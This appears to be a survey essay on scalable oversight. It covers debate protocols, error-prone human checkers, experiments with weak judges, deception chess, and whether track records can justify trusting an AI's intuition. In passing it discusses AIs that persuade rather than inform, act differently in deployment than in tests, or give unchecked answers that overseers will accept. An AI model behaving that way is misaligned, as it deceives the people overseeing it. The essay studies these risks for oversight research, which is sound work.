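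In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgement and "expertise-limited verification" as separate bottlenecks in human supervision. Juries look more promising for biased judgement, because if only the AI has the relevant expertise, every possible juror lacks it.

### A person who makes mistakes while checking

In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc drop the idea that human judgment defines whether a claim is true, and treat the human as a checker who can make mistakes. An AI defends the claim while the human runs a series of checks on it. The human rejects the claim if any check fails, or if the permitted rounds run out before there is enough evidence.

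Two numbers describe each check. The first, q, is an upper limit on the probability that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check properly. The second, c, is a lower limit on the probability that the person does carry it out properly. A false claim therefore passes the check, as actually performed, with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

A running score starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, whatever the AI says. A true claim must pass every check, so its guaranteed minimum chance of acceptance falls with each check in which the person might make a mistake or the AI might answer badly.

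The main example is an AI that claims a conference schedule has no conflicts. With 100 requirements to satisfy, an organiser who checks one at random has at least a 1% chance of finding a conflict if there is one, so q is 0.99. If the organiser makes each comparison properly 90% of the time, q̄ is 0.991, and it takes 332 passed checks to bring δ down to 5%, but the organiser only has time for 20. Even with enough time, the organiser would have 332 opportunities to misread a correct schedule, so the minimum chance of accepting it that the theorem guarantees would be close to zero.

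Some tasks have much better checks. To verify the product of two large tables of numbers, or matrices, a person could redo the whole multiplication, which would reveal any error if done properly. Zhang and colleagues assume a person would do this properly about 94% of the time, and so would accept a wrong product at most about 6% of the time. Freivalds' test uses random numbers to catch a wrong product at least half the time, with much less arithmetic. If a person performs the test properly about 99% of the time, repeating it five times lowers the limit to about 3%. The 94% and 99% figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

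Whoever applies the method has to supply q and c. q may follow from the structure of the task, as it does for the schedule, where selection is random. c is harder to justify because this limit must hold after every possible conversation, including one with an AI that gives accurate answers in a form that makes them hard to check. Zhang and colleagues say that an average success rate is not evidence for such a limit.

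In the mammogram example, suppose the check is to look at a patch and decide whether the AI's description of it is right. A perfect reader would catch every false description, so q is 0. The developers see that an untrained judge reads 90% of ordinary patches correctly, so they set c to 0.9. The first pass raises the score to 10, and a second look at the same patch raises it to 100, above the 20 needed for a δ of 5%. But a judge who misreads the faint pattern once will probably misread it again. For patches with this pattern, the true value of c is close to zero, so a pass should barely raise the score.

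With the correct value of c, the method would be safe but useless here, because the judge would never collect enough evidence to accept anything. The judge can't supply that value because they haven't noticed anything wrong. A radiologist could estimate it by comparing the judge's answers with biopsies, but then the developers might as well appoint the radiologist as judge. If only the AI can recognise the pattern, biopsies could still show how often people missed it in past patients, but they could not provide a limit that holds for every new patch the AI might choose.

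Zhang and colleagues also report simulations, run without the scoring rule, in which one AI questions another. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers and 15% of the wrong ones without any change. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood. A more capable pair did better on the same exam. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 73% of GPT-5.5's correct answers and 37% of the wrong ones.

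### Knowing where a theory stops working

Zhang and colleagues' method excludes contested judgments because it needs claims that are either true or false. Dai is most concerned about philosophy, where it is often unclear whether people's judgments are reliable and there may be no experiment to correct them.

In a longer exchange with Irving, Dai argued that people easily accept wrong philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. Philosophers in the same tradition strongly disagree, and each remains confident. Dai hoped that humanity could still make progress if left to itself, but thought the process was too fragile to withstand much outside pressure. Debate training would apply such pressure because it rewards AIs for saying whatever persuades the judge.

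Irving suggested relying on H less. People could use the judgments they are good at to check a formal theory of part of a subject, and software could then use the theory to answer some of the questions that would otherwise go to H. Dai replied that formal theories in philosophy tend to look good at first and then turn out to be flawed. Two examples were decision theory, which studies how to choose rationally, and Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of predicting data that favours simple explanations. Irving thought both had lasted well within their limits, as Newton's physics has. Dai was still worried, because an AI trained by debate would get some physics questions badly wrong if it had to answer them from Newton's laws, and an adversary could exploit this.

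Irving then argued that judges can know the limits of a theory without knowing what will replace it. Suppose people have theory A, and the AIs have discovered a better theory, B, which no judge can follow. The judge may know the range of energies and distances over which experimenters have tested A. A debater can point out that a question depends on using A outside this range, and the judge can decline to answer. The judge would then admit ignorance instead of unknowingly giving a wrong answer, so the protocol would lose completeness but keep its soundness.

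The history of physics supports part of this. A physicist in 1850 who had no idea of relativity could still have listed the speeds at which people had tested Newton's laws. Decades before Einstein explained why, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit those laws. But these physicists had measurements showing where the theory had worked, and they knew to record speed and distance. A judge who lacks a concept may not know which features make a new question different from familiar ones. The exam question about caffeine looks like any other comparison of marks to someone who has never heard of regression to the mean.

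Irving believes philosophy is in a similar position to physics before relativity, because philosophers already know of specific problems on which the older decision theories fail and have several candidate replacements. Dai thinks the state of decision theory is far more confusing than that. Another participant thinks ethics and decision theory have no ground truth, and that deciding how to deliberate about them is a separate problem from making debate work.

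Irving acknowledged that his solution limits what people can get from AI, since the AIs would know theory B but people couldn't use it. This limit is tolerable only if people can manage without B. If several AIs are competing and B gives a decisive advantage, those who refuse to go beyond A will lose.

### Alignment research that people cannot evaluate

Developers may soon need to judge AI-written research on whether AI is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on aligning their successors. Each round ends with an estimate of the probability that the next AI is secretly pursuing its own goals. They argue that this estimate could be disastrously wrong even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone.

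The problem arises in tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people systematically misjudge. Developers can't safely release an advanced AI to see whether it causes harm, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how far these results apply to the real system. If AI agents learn from human approval, training removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

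Bowkis and colleagues expect some of these mistakes to be unlike any a person would make. They also warn that a correct solution might depend on concepts people don't have, or on rules of thumb an AI has learned from vast amounts of data. These would be concept and tacit gaps that no human expert could fill.

Reviewers can also make mistakes when they combine results that are individually sound. Suppose ten papers each conclude that the next AI is safe, and each paper's method would miss a dangerous AI 30% of the time. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten would miss it would be about one in 170,000. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AIs behave, and there is a 5% chance that this theory is wrong in a way that makes every method miss the danger, the chance is at least one in 20. Agents with the same weights and training data are especially likely to make the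 same errors, and their human reviewers may share biases too.

Scientists have often recovered from shared mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's special relativity persuaded them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this kind of correction, because developers might release a dangerous AI before anyone found the error.

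Bowkis and colleagues see scalable oversight as one of the two main candidate solutions, along with training on easier tasks in the hope that good performance carries over to harder ones. But they object that current oversight protocols assume one person can answer each subtask clearly and correctly. In alignment research, some subtasks will still require difficult judgments on which experts disagree, such as how relevant a particular experiment is. Breaking up the research would help if people could judge each part more reliably than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true. Bowkis and colleagues propose studying this with tasks that experts find easy to judge and non-experts find hard, so that the experts' answers can reveal the non-experts' mistakes.

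## What experiments with human and AI judges have tested

Experimenters have been pairing weak judges with stronger advisers since 2018. Most made the judge weak by withholding information, so the best evidence is about judges who lack information.

### Hidden pictures

In the first debate experiment, Irving and colleagues showed pictures of handwritten digits to two AI debaters, one of which had to argue for a wrong digit. Each debater named a digit, and then they took turns revealing single pixels. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only those pixels and decided which of the two digits fitted them better.

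With six pixels picked at random, the classifier identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters picked the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the pictures, even though Irving and colleagues counted a picture as a loss if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. With four pixels, the corresponding figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Much of this improvement depended on making the dishonest debater name its digit in advance. When it didn't have to, and won if the judge chose any wrong digit, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

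The rules also explain why some of the lies worked. The debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. It was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 because the honest debater could not point to the gap where an 8 would have a line.

Irving and colleagues wanted to study debaters that reason better than the judge, but that was hard to arrange with the AIs of 2018, so they used debaters that knew more than the judge instead. The judge in their game mostly lacked pixels rather than the ability to recognise digits, since a classifier of this kind recognises almost every digit when it sees the whole picture. It did lack one skill, which was allowing for someone choosing the pixels, because it had trained on random ones.

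Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, in which two debaters describe a photo of a cat or a dog to a judge who can't see it. Each debater may reveal one pixel. Alice might say that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. If Bob says it is a blade of grass, Alice can reply that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They played this only informally and found it extremely difficult to lie. But their judges already knew what a cat's eye looks like, unlike the untrained judge of mammograms, who doesn't know how to recognise a tumour.

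The 2018 game compared debate only with random pixels. A later version added pictures of clothing and everyday objects, let the judge see four of a picture's 36 squares, and compared debate with consultancy. A judge shown the four best squares could nearly match a classifier that saw the whole picture, which confirms that the judge could interpret what it saw but lacked information. When the judge had trained on random squares, the strongest consultants committed to the right answer less often than the strongest debaters, by 5 to 23 percentage points, because the consultants found squares that misled the judge. When the judge had trained on squares chosen by the AIs, debate no longer had a meaningful advantage. On digits, when the judge was told which answer the AI was defending, both methods reached about 94%. So debate may beat consultancy in experiments with inexperienced judges partly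 because a lone adviser can exploit their inexperience.

### Hidden stories

In the next experiments, judges answered questions about a text hidden from them. According to Kenton and colleagues, Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people debate reading comprehension questions for human judges, and neither one-turn nor two-turn debates significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer debates and more skilled debaters. They recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories, around 28,000 characters long, that only the debaters could read. The judge saw the arguments and short quotations that the software certified as genuine, could ask questions, and chose when to stop.

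The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and in 74% of 96 consultancies, in which the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Some questions were flawed, so Michael and colleagues put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%. The debates were shorter than the consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0, and revealed only 3.5% of the story.

Michael and colleagues examined why judges chose the wrong answer, but they had only about 24 such debates to study. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 29%, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held. The judges were also overconfident. When they were at least 95% sure after a debate, they were right 88% of the time.

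Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies. They did better when the AI consultant was lying (87%) than when it was honest (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could spot a badly executed lie but always had some doubt about an honest consultant.

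Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters on the same kind of task and got better results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* recounts that, in their study, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further.

These gains shrink when the judge can see the text. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take this as a sign that some of the benefit comes from finding evidence rather than checking it better. A debater who quotes the decisive sentence saves the judge from searching for it among 28,000 characters. A judge who has the story may find the sentence alone, and then the quotation adds little. Kenton and colleagues found the same pattern on three tasks with hidden articles. Every AI judge they tried, even the weakest, did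 best when it simply read the article.

Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only "a limited notion of expertise gap". Their judges could understand every quotation they saw. In a tree of claims, this means the judges could answer the leaf questions once the debaters had led them to those questions.

### Judges who see everything but are less capable

Kenton and colleagues also tested judges who had the same material as the debaters. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater on nine tasks, with four models as judges, ranging from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The tasks without a hidden article covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge and very difficult science questions.

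Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. But consultancy is easy to beat when half the consultants have to argue for the wrong answer, so Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with a judge answering alone. On the text questions without an article, debate helped GPT-3.5 and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better without debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging debates between copies of itself. One explanation is that debate helps only judges weak enough to need help but strong enough to use it. Another, from Kenton and colleagues, is that developers train models to answer questions directly and not to judge debates.

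A different comparison was more encouraging. Kenton and colleagues looked separately at cases where the AI had argued for the answer it preferred, since in practice nobody would assign an AI a wrong answer to defend. On questions without an article or image, that answer was right 84% of the time. When it was wrong, judges who heard only the consultant usually accepted it, while judges who also heard an opponent were much more likely to notice the error. But judges who heard an opponent were also somewhat more likely to reject a right answer.

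By 2026, experimenters had stronger models and a better idea of when an opponent helps. Elasky and colleagues had one AI, the proposer, solve a programming problem or a logic puzzle made of coloured grids. A second copy of that AI, the critic, then said whether it agreed and why. Neither had to defend a position it thought was false. A weaker AI saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, and judged whether the answer was correct. They compared this setup with one in which the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

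The table below shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which averages how well the judge identified right answers and how well it identified wrong ones. It also shows what share of the judge's correct verdicts involved some checking of its own.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge did its own checking, without a critic | Judge did its own checking, with a critic |
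|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Both conditions held for the first three pairs, and neither held for the other two. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone doesn't explain why the critic helped in only some pairs. The critic mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers, and almost all the benefit came from its first message rather than from further rounds of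 argument.

Elasky and colleagues call their condition a hypothesis because it is based on five pairs. The gain for the first pair also fell to 7.3 points when they gave the judge simpler instructions.

Their summary of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describes a case from each group. In the first case, the task was to build a tree, a branching network with one root, from n nodes so that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to a given number, s. The proposer's program rejected s only if it was smaller than n. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when every other node hangs directly from the root. With three nodes, for example, the total is at least 5, but the program would accept a request for 3. The judge worked this out for itself and changed its verdict.

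In the second case, a program gave the wrong output when n was 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge wrote a table of checks that included n = 0, but the table relied on a special rule that the program did not contain. The judge then rejected the critic's objection with high confidence.

Both judges had everything they needed, except that one was careless and the other did not know where to look. If an untrained judge were assessing mammograms with a radiologist as critic, the first of the two conditions would hold, because the radiologist would be far better than the judge at recognising tumours. But the judge would have no way to check the radiologist's claim about a patch of the image, and could only decide whether to believe it. If the condition that Elasky and colleagues found applies here too, the critic would not help.

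### Judges who know less about the subject

Other experiments used subjects the judge didn't know. Bowman and colleagues (2022) let people question a language model while answering difficult multiple-choice questions. The people and the model together did better than either alone, which looked like early evidence that people can oversee a model that knows more than they do.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people were less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one message with the model. This suggests that some people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

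This rule can beat both the person and the model without anyone checking the model's answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right 70% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. The person gets 30% right and, by deferring to the model on the rest, another 49%, for a total of 79%. If the model improves to 98%, the same rule gives 98.6%, only 0.6 points more than the model alone. The person also catches none of the model's mistakes on the questions they can't answer, where oversight matters most.

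Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions people would rarely know the answers to. They asked 192 participants about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each participant answered four questions. The model's own answer was right on exactly three of them, and participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Their accuracy was 55% at first, just above chance, and rose to 71% after they questioned the model. This was significantly below the 75% they would have got by always accepting its answer.

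On the questions the model had got wrong, participants were right in 72 of 192 cases, or about 38%. In 40 of those 72, they had caught the model contradicting itself, put together an answer from several of its replies, or both. In another 20, the model had given the right answer this time. Half the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers, which made no significant difference overall but did help on the questions the model had got wrong.

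In a second experiment, participants could research the model's answers online. They became more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones. This counts against the idea that a document closes an information gap. A person who expects the model to be right may look for pages that agree with its answer, or may not know enough about the subject to see that a page contradicts that answer. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simple methods they tested, and write that their results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly".

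In the largest recent experiment with human judges, the judges also heard from an opposing debater. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, used 100 pairs of claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One pair concerned whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only funded exploratory research. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and the judges were non-experts recruited online. The experimenters collected 507 decisions across five conditions and balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

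In the main condition, where one person judged one debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. Part of the rise in the debate condition may be regression to the mean. Judges who were only guessing and happened to start at 41% would tend to move back towards 50% if they guessed again. Judges in the consultancy condition started at about 50%, so guessing again would not tend to raise their accuracy. After the debate, judges were 7.6 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

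Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when the experimenters combined several people's verdicts and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence. Letting people discuss the debate before deciding did not improve accuracy. The gain from combining verdicts gives some support to Voudouris's idea of a jury, at least for subjects that some jurors know more about than others.

AI judges gained less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but the change was not statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The experimenters suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge doesn't have. The facts were probably in the larger models' training data, so the debates gave them little new information.

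That explanation also implies that the human judges mostly lacked information, since anyone can look up whether supersonic airliners ever carried passengers and understand the answer. Unlike the judges in the hidden-story experiments, they had no certified quotations and had to decide which debater's account to believe.

### Chess players whose advisers may lie

The closest thing to a test of a gap in tacit knowledge involves chess. In principle, enough computation would close the gap between a weak player and a strong one, but in a three-hour game the weak player also needs intuition developed through practice.

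Zane (2023), in *Deception Chess*, describes a game in which a weak player had three much stronger advisers, one honest and two trying to make the player lose. The opponent was a computer program that Zane expected to be somewhat stronger than the player and weaker than the advisers. The player and advisers discussed each move in an online chat.

The player won, but put a 70% chance on one of the liars being the honest adviser. That liar had given good advice for the first half of the game to win the player's trust, but the program's position collapsed before he could use that trust. He once made up a warning that the player's queen might get trapped, to steer the player away from what looked like the best move. Later analysis by a chess program showed that the danger was real, so the lie had saved the player from a possibly disastrous mistake. The player felt it was much easier to judge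 the suggested moves than to think of them, but doubted that this would hold with a larger gap in skill.

Zane organised only one more game. This time the player was new to chess, the advisers were stronger, and the player lost. On move 22, the honest adviser insisted that a capture was a horrible blunder. One of the liars recommended it and the player, who was running out of time, made it at once. He said afterwards that he had been sure this adviser was lying.

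The second game shows how an argument can fail when the skill gap is large. The player couldn't follow specific lines more than a move or two ahead, so the advisers could hardly discuss them. They argued from general principles instead, which made it harder for the honest adviser to justify his suggestions. Like Ryle's imaginary chess player, the player couldn't tell which principle fitted the position, and two advisers were choosing principles to mislead him.

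Two games can't establish much, and in the second the player misunderstood the notation and was short of time. The experiment also included no comparison games in which the player had no advisers, or had one honest adviser and one liar.

### How to isolate a concept gap or a tacit gap

To test debate on a tacit gap, an experimenter has to show that the judge's problem isn't one of the other three. Suppose the judges have never studied a mammogram, and hospital records show which women had cancer. Before any debates take place, the experimenter gives different groups of judges different kinds of help and measures how well they read the images:

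| Help | Gap it should close |
|---|---|
| As long as they like with each image | Computation |
| The patient's age, medical history and earlier images | Information |
| A lesson on anatomy and the terms that radiologists use | Concept |
| Several hundred practice images, each followed by the diagnosis | Tacit |

If practice is the only thing that makes a large difference, the gap is in tacit knowledge. The experiment also needs a group that spends the same time on the practice images without learning the diagnoses, because familiarity with the images alone might help.

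Two radiologists then debate new images, one arguing for cancer and the other against. The judges have had the lesson but not the practice, and they see the whole image. The experiment should compare their accuracy with that of judges who had the lesson but no debate, and with that of judges who practised. If debate raised accuracy from 50% to 60%, the experiment would need nearly 400 independent judgments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

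Michael and colleagues told their judges the right answer after each debate so that the judges would learn from their mistakes. That suited their experiment, but in this one it would give judges practice with feedback and gradually close the gap that the experiment is meant to study.

Judges might also pick the right side without learning anything from the image. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges seem to have recognised bad lies by the way it told them. To check for this, some judges should read the same debates with the wrong image or no image. If they do just as well, the judges who saw the right image were judging the debaters rather than the tumour. Judging the debaters would not help against an AI whose training had taught it to lie smoothly.

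Nobody seems to have published an experiment like this. Raat and colleagues came close to the first half of it when they found that undergraduates stayed close to chance on mammograms after a short lesson, but their students had no debaters to help them. Kenton and colleagues ran debates about images that the judge could see. But Gemini 1.5 Pro was their only model that could read images, so it was both debater and judge, and the judge was exactly as good at reading images as the debaters were.

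A concept gap should be easier to isolate, because the experimenter can close it at will. Experimenters could choose questions that depend on a single idea, such as regression to the mean, and confirm that people usually answer them correctly after a ten-minute lesson. Judges who haven't had the lesson would then watch either a debate in which the debaters may explain the idea or one in which they may only name it. The difference in accuracy would show how well an honest debater can teach a judge while an opponent tries to confuse the judge. A third group would see only the last question of the debate, as H may do in the recursive protocols.

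Participants probably lacked some of the concepts needed for the law and medicine questions that Recchia and colleagues used, but they may also have lacked facts, and the experiment didn't separate the two. No other published experiment seems to have done so.

Chess would let experimenters study much larger gaps between judges and advisers than radiology does. Programs now play far better than any person, so a program can supply the right answer even when grandmasters disagree. Judges could see single positions, rather than whole games, in which the best move has no short justification. One strong adviser would recommend that move and another would recommend a worse one. Experimenters could vary the strength of the judges and advisers to find out how large the gap has to be before the honest adviser no longer has an advantage.

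## Trusting an intuition because of its track record

A chess player who can't follow an adviser's reasoning can still look up how many games the adviser has won. Patients rely on radiologists in a similar way. Most would get little from an explanation of a grey patch on a scan, but they can understand that a radiologist has been right 95 times out of 100. If the untrained judge could assess an AI by its track record, it might not matter that nobody can put the AI's skill into words.

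### A novice and two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, studies a situation much like a debate. Two self-described experts give a novice conflicting answers, and the novice has to decide whom to believe without becoming an expert. Goldman traces the problem back to Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

Goldman calls a statement *exoteric* if the novice can assess it from their own knowledge, and *esoteric* if they can't. Suppose two radiologists disagree about a patch. "It wasn't there two years ago" is exoteric if the novice can compare the two images. "The margin is spiculated" is esoteric at least until someone explains that "spiculated" means spiky. This is a concept gap. "The edge is spiky and not just blurred" uses ordinary words, but a novice may still not be able to tell whether it's true, which is closer to a tacit gap. Goldman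 presumes that esoteric statements make up a large part of an expert's argument. The novice will also have trouble telling how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion.

He lists five sources of evidence that might help the novice choose:

| Source | What the novice considers | What debate supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | The experts' reasons and their replies to each other | Both |
| Agreement | How many other experts take each side | Nothing, unless other experts take part |
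| Appraisals | Qualifications, and ratings by people who know the field | Nothing that separates two copies of one model |
| Interests | Whether either expert has a reason to lie or a bias | Both debaters gain by winning, so this favours neither |
| Track record | How often each expert has been right before | Nothing by itself, though a debater can cite a record |

A novice can use experts' arguments directly, by assessing the reasons, or indirectly, by working out from the exchange which expert knows more. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, that is some evidence that the first is better informed, even if the novice can't assess the rebuttals. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a less reliable sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses produce them too. Debate training would probably weaken both signs, since an AI rewarded for persuading judges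 will learn to always have a reply ready.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it "extremely unpromising" for a novice to settle a dispute between experts by assessing the issue itself. In debate, the judge tries to do something close to this on a narrower issue, but narrowing the issue may not be enough when the judge lacks the debaters' tacit knowledge.

Counting how many experts agree doesn't help much when they share the same mistakes, as jurors with the same gap in their knowledge do. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds no evidence. In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that the general principle behind this argument is sometimes false.

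Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, but a novice who can't assess an expert's answers seems unable to count how many were right. His solution is that a statement only experts can assess at one time (an "esoteric" statement) can become one that novices can assess later (an "exoteric" one). Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a diagnosis that only a radiologist could make on Monday may be plain to everyone on Friday, when the biopsy result arrives.

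### When an intuition can earn a good record

Some experienced professionals have no intuitive skill, so their track records won't show any. Daniel Kahneman studied the mistakes people make when they rely on intuition, and Gary Klein studied experts whose intuitions were right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) write that they expected to disagree but came to accept the same two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable signs of what is going on, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

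Nurses in intensive care units for newborns can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. By contrast, experts who made long-term political forecasts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the environment, arguing that large historical events are too complex for anyone to predict that far ahead.

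People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early twentieth-century doctor often felt that particular patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by touching their tongues with unwashed hands, which gave them the disease and would have made his track record look excellent.

Confidence in an intuition is a poor substitute for a track record. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt no less sure. Skill can also vary between related tasks. Financial analysts, for example, may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced.

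An AI that learned from a million mammograms with biopsy results meets both conditions, and it may succeed where the signs are too faint for people. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgments with mechanical methods such as formulas. The mechanical methods did better in about half the studies and the experts in eight, partly because a formula uses weak evidence consistently. But an AI that learned from people's approval to judge whether contracts are fair may get feedback like the typhoid doctor's, because a mistake that the raters share would look like a success.

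### What 300 correct answers prove

Suppose an AI diagnoses 300 randomly chosen patients without seeing their biopsy results and gets every one right. An AI with an error rate of 1% would do this about 5% of the time (0.99<sup>300</sup>). The judge can therefore be 95% confident, in the statistician's sense, that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, n tests without a mistake put the limit on the error rate at about 3/n, so 30 tests give 10% and 3,000 give 0.1%. With three mistakes in 300, the limit would be about 2.6%.

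A perfect score can be weak evidence of skill. If one woman in 200 at a screening clinic has cancer, a program that always answers "no cancer" has a 22% chance of being right about 300 women in a row. The program is useless, even though its error rate is below 1%. Goldman points out that many expert answers can't be lucky guesses, because a doctor, for example, has to choose among tens of thousands of medicines. This argument doesn't apply to a yes-or-no diagnosis, which has only two possible answers.

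The judge therefore needs separate records for patients with and without cancer. Suppose the AI is right for 99% of the patients in each group. Out of 10,000 women at the same clinic, it will find nearly all of the 50 who have cancer and wrongly report a tumour in about 100 others. A judge who knows only that the AI has reported a tumour should expect the report to be wrong about two times out of three.

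A track record also looks weaker when it covers only disputed cases. Suppose the AI misdiagnoses 2% of patients and a radiologist misdiagnoses 3%, including 1% whom they both get wrong. They disagree about 3% of patients, and those are the cases the judge has to decide. The AI is right in 98% of all cases but in only two-thirds of the disputed ones.

An AI with many heuristics can also choose which record to mention. Among 1,000 heuristics no better than a coin toss, about one will answer ten yes-or-no questions in a row correctly. If the AI can pick a heuristic after the tests, the judge needs nearly 1,000 tests of each one, instead of 300, for the same assurance. The judge can avoid this problem by making the AI name the heuristic before the tests.

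### Cases the record doesn't cover

As in PAC verification, the limit holds only for patients drawn the same way as the 300, so it is no longer guaranteed if the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to treat younger patients. Even if nothing changes, 300 tests have about a 74% chance of including nobody with a condition that affects one patient in 1,000. The AI could misdiagnose every patient with that condition and still have an overall error rate well below 1%. Trained debaters may also argue about unusual cases far more often than those cases appear in tests.

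A good expert might notice that a case is unfamiliar and say so. Kahneman and Klein report that weather forecasters and structural engineers usually decline to answer questions outside their competence, and attribute this partly to clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. An AI might learn the same habit if its training penalized overconfident answers to unfamiliar questions, but developers would have to know which questions were unfamiliar to it.

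If an AI predicts whether patients will be alive in ten years, developers will have replaced it long before its record is complete. The record may also miss some mistakes permanently. Doctors mostly biopsy patches that look suspicious, so when the AI wrongly calls a patch healthy and nobody objects, the error may never be discovered. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* adds that the most direct feedback can be unsafe to collect.

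A track record also gives no reason for trust if the AI can tell tests from real use, because an AI that was honest only in tests could pass any number of them. AISI's research agenda *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists AIs that learn to behave differently in deployment than in training among its concerns.

One remedy is to choose the test cases after the AI has answered. A hospital could have the AI diagnose every patient and then pick 300 at random for closer investigation. The AI could not treat those cases differently, because they would not have been chosen yet. This doesn't work for questions that nobody can ever check, since the AI may recognise them. The AI in Friedl and colleagues' weather example could have a perfect record on temperature and rainfall, which the developers measure, and still give whatever answers they would accept about sunshine.

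### A track record as an argument in a debate

A debater who can't explain an intuition could defend the intuition's record instead. Alice might argue as follows:

1. The network diagnosed 300 randomly chosen patients, half of them with cancer, and biopsies confirmed every diagnosis.
2. This patient is a case of the same kind.
3. The network reports a tumour in this patient.
4. So this patient probably has a tumour.

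The judge can check the first claim against the hospital's files and the third by running the network. A mistake in one or two of the 300 outcomes would hardly affect the conclusion. But the conclusion depends heavily on the second claim, and Bob will attack it. He might say that only ten of the tests were on women under 40 with dense breast tissue. Alice might reply that 80 were on patches of this size. Both statements can be true, and the judge has to decide which group matters.

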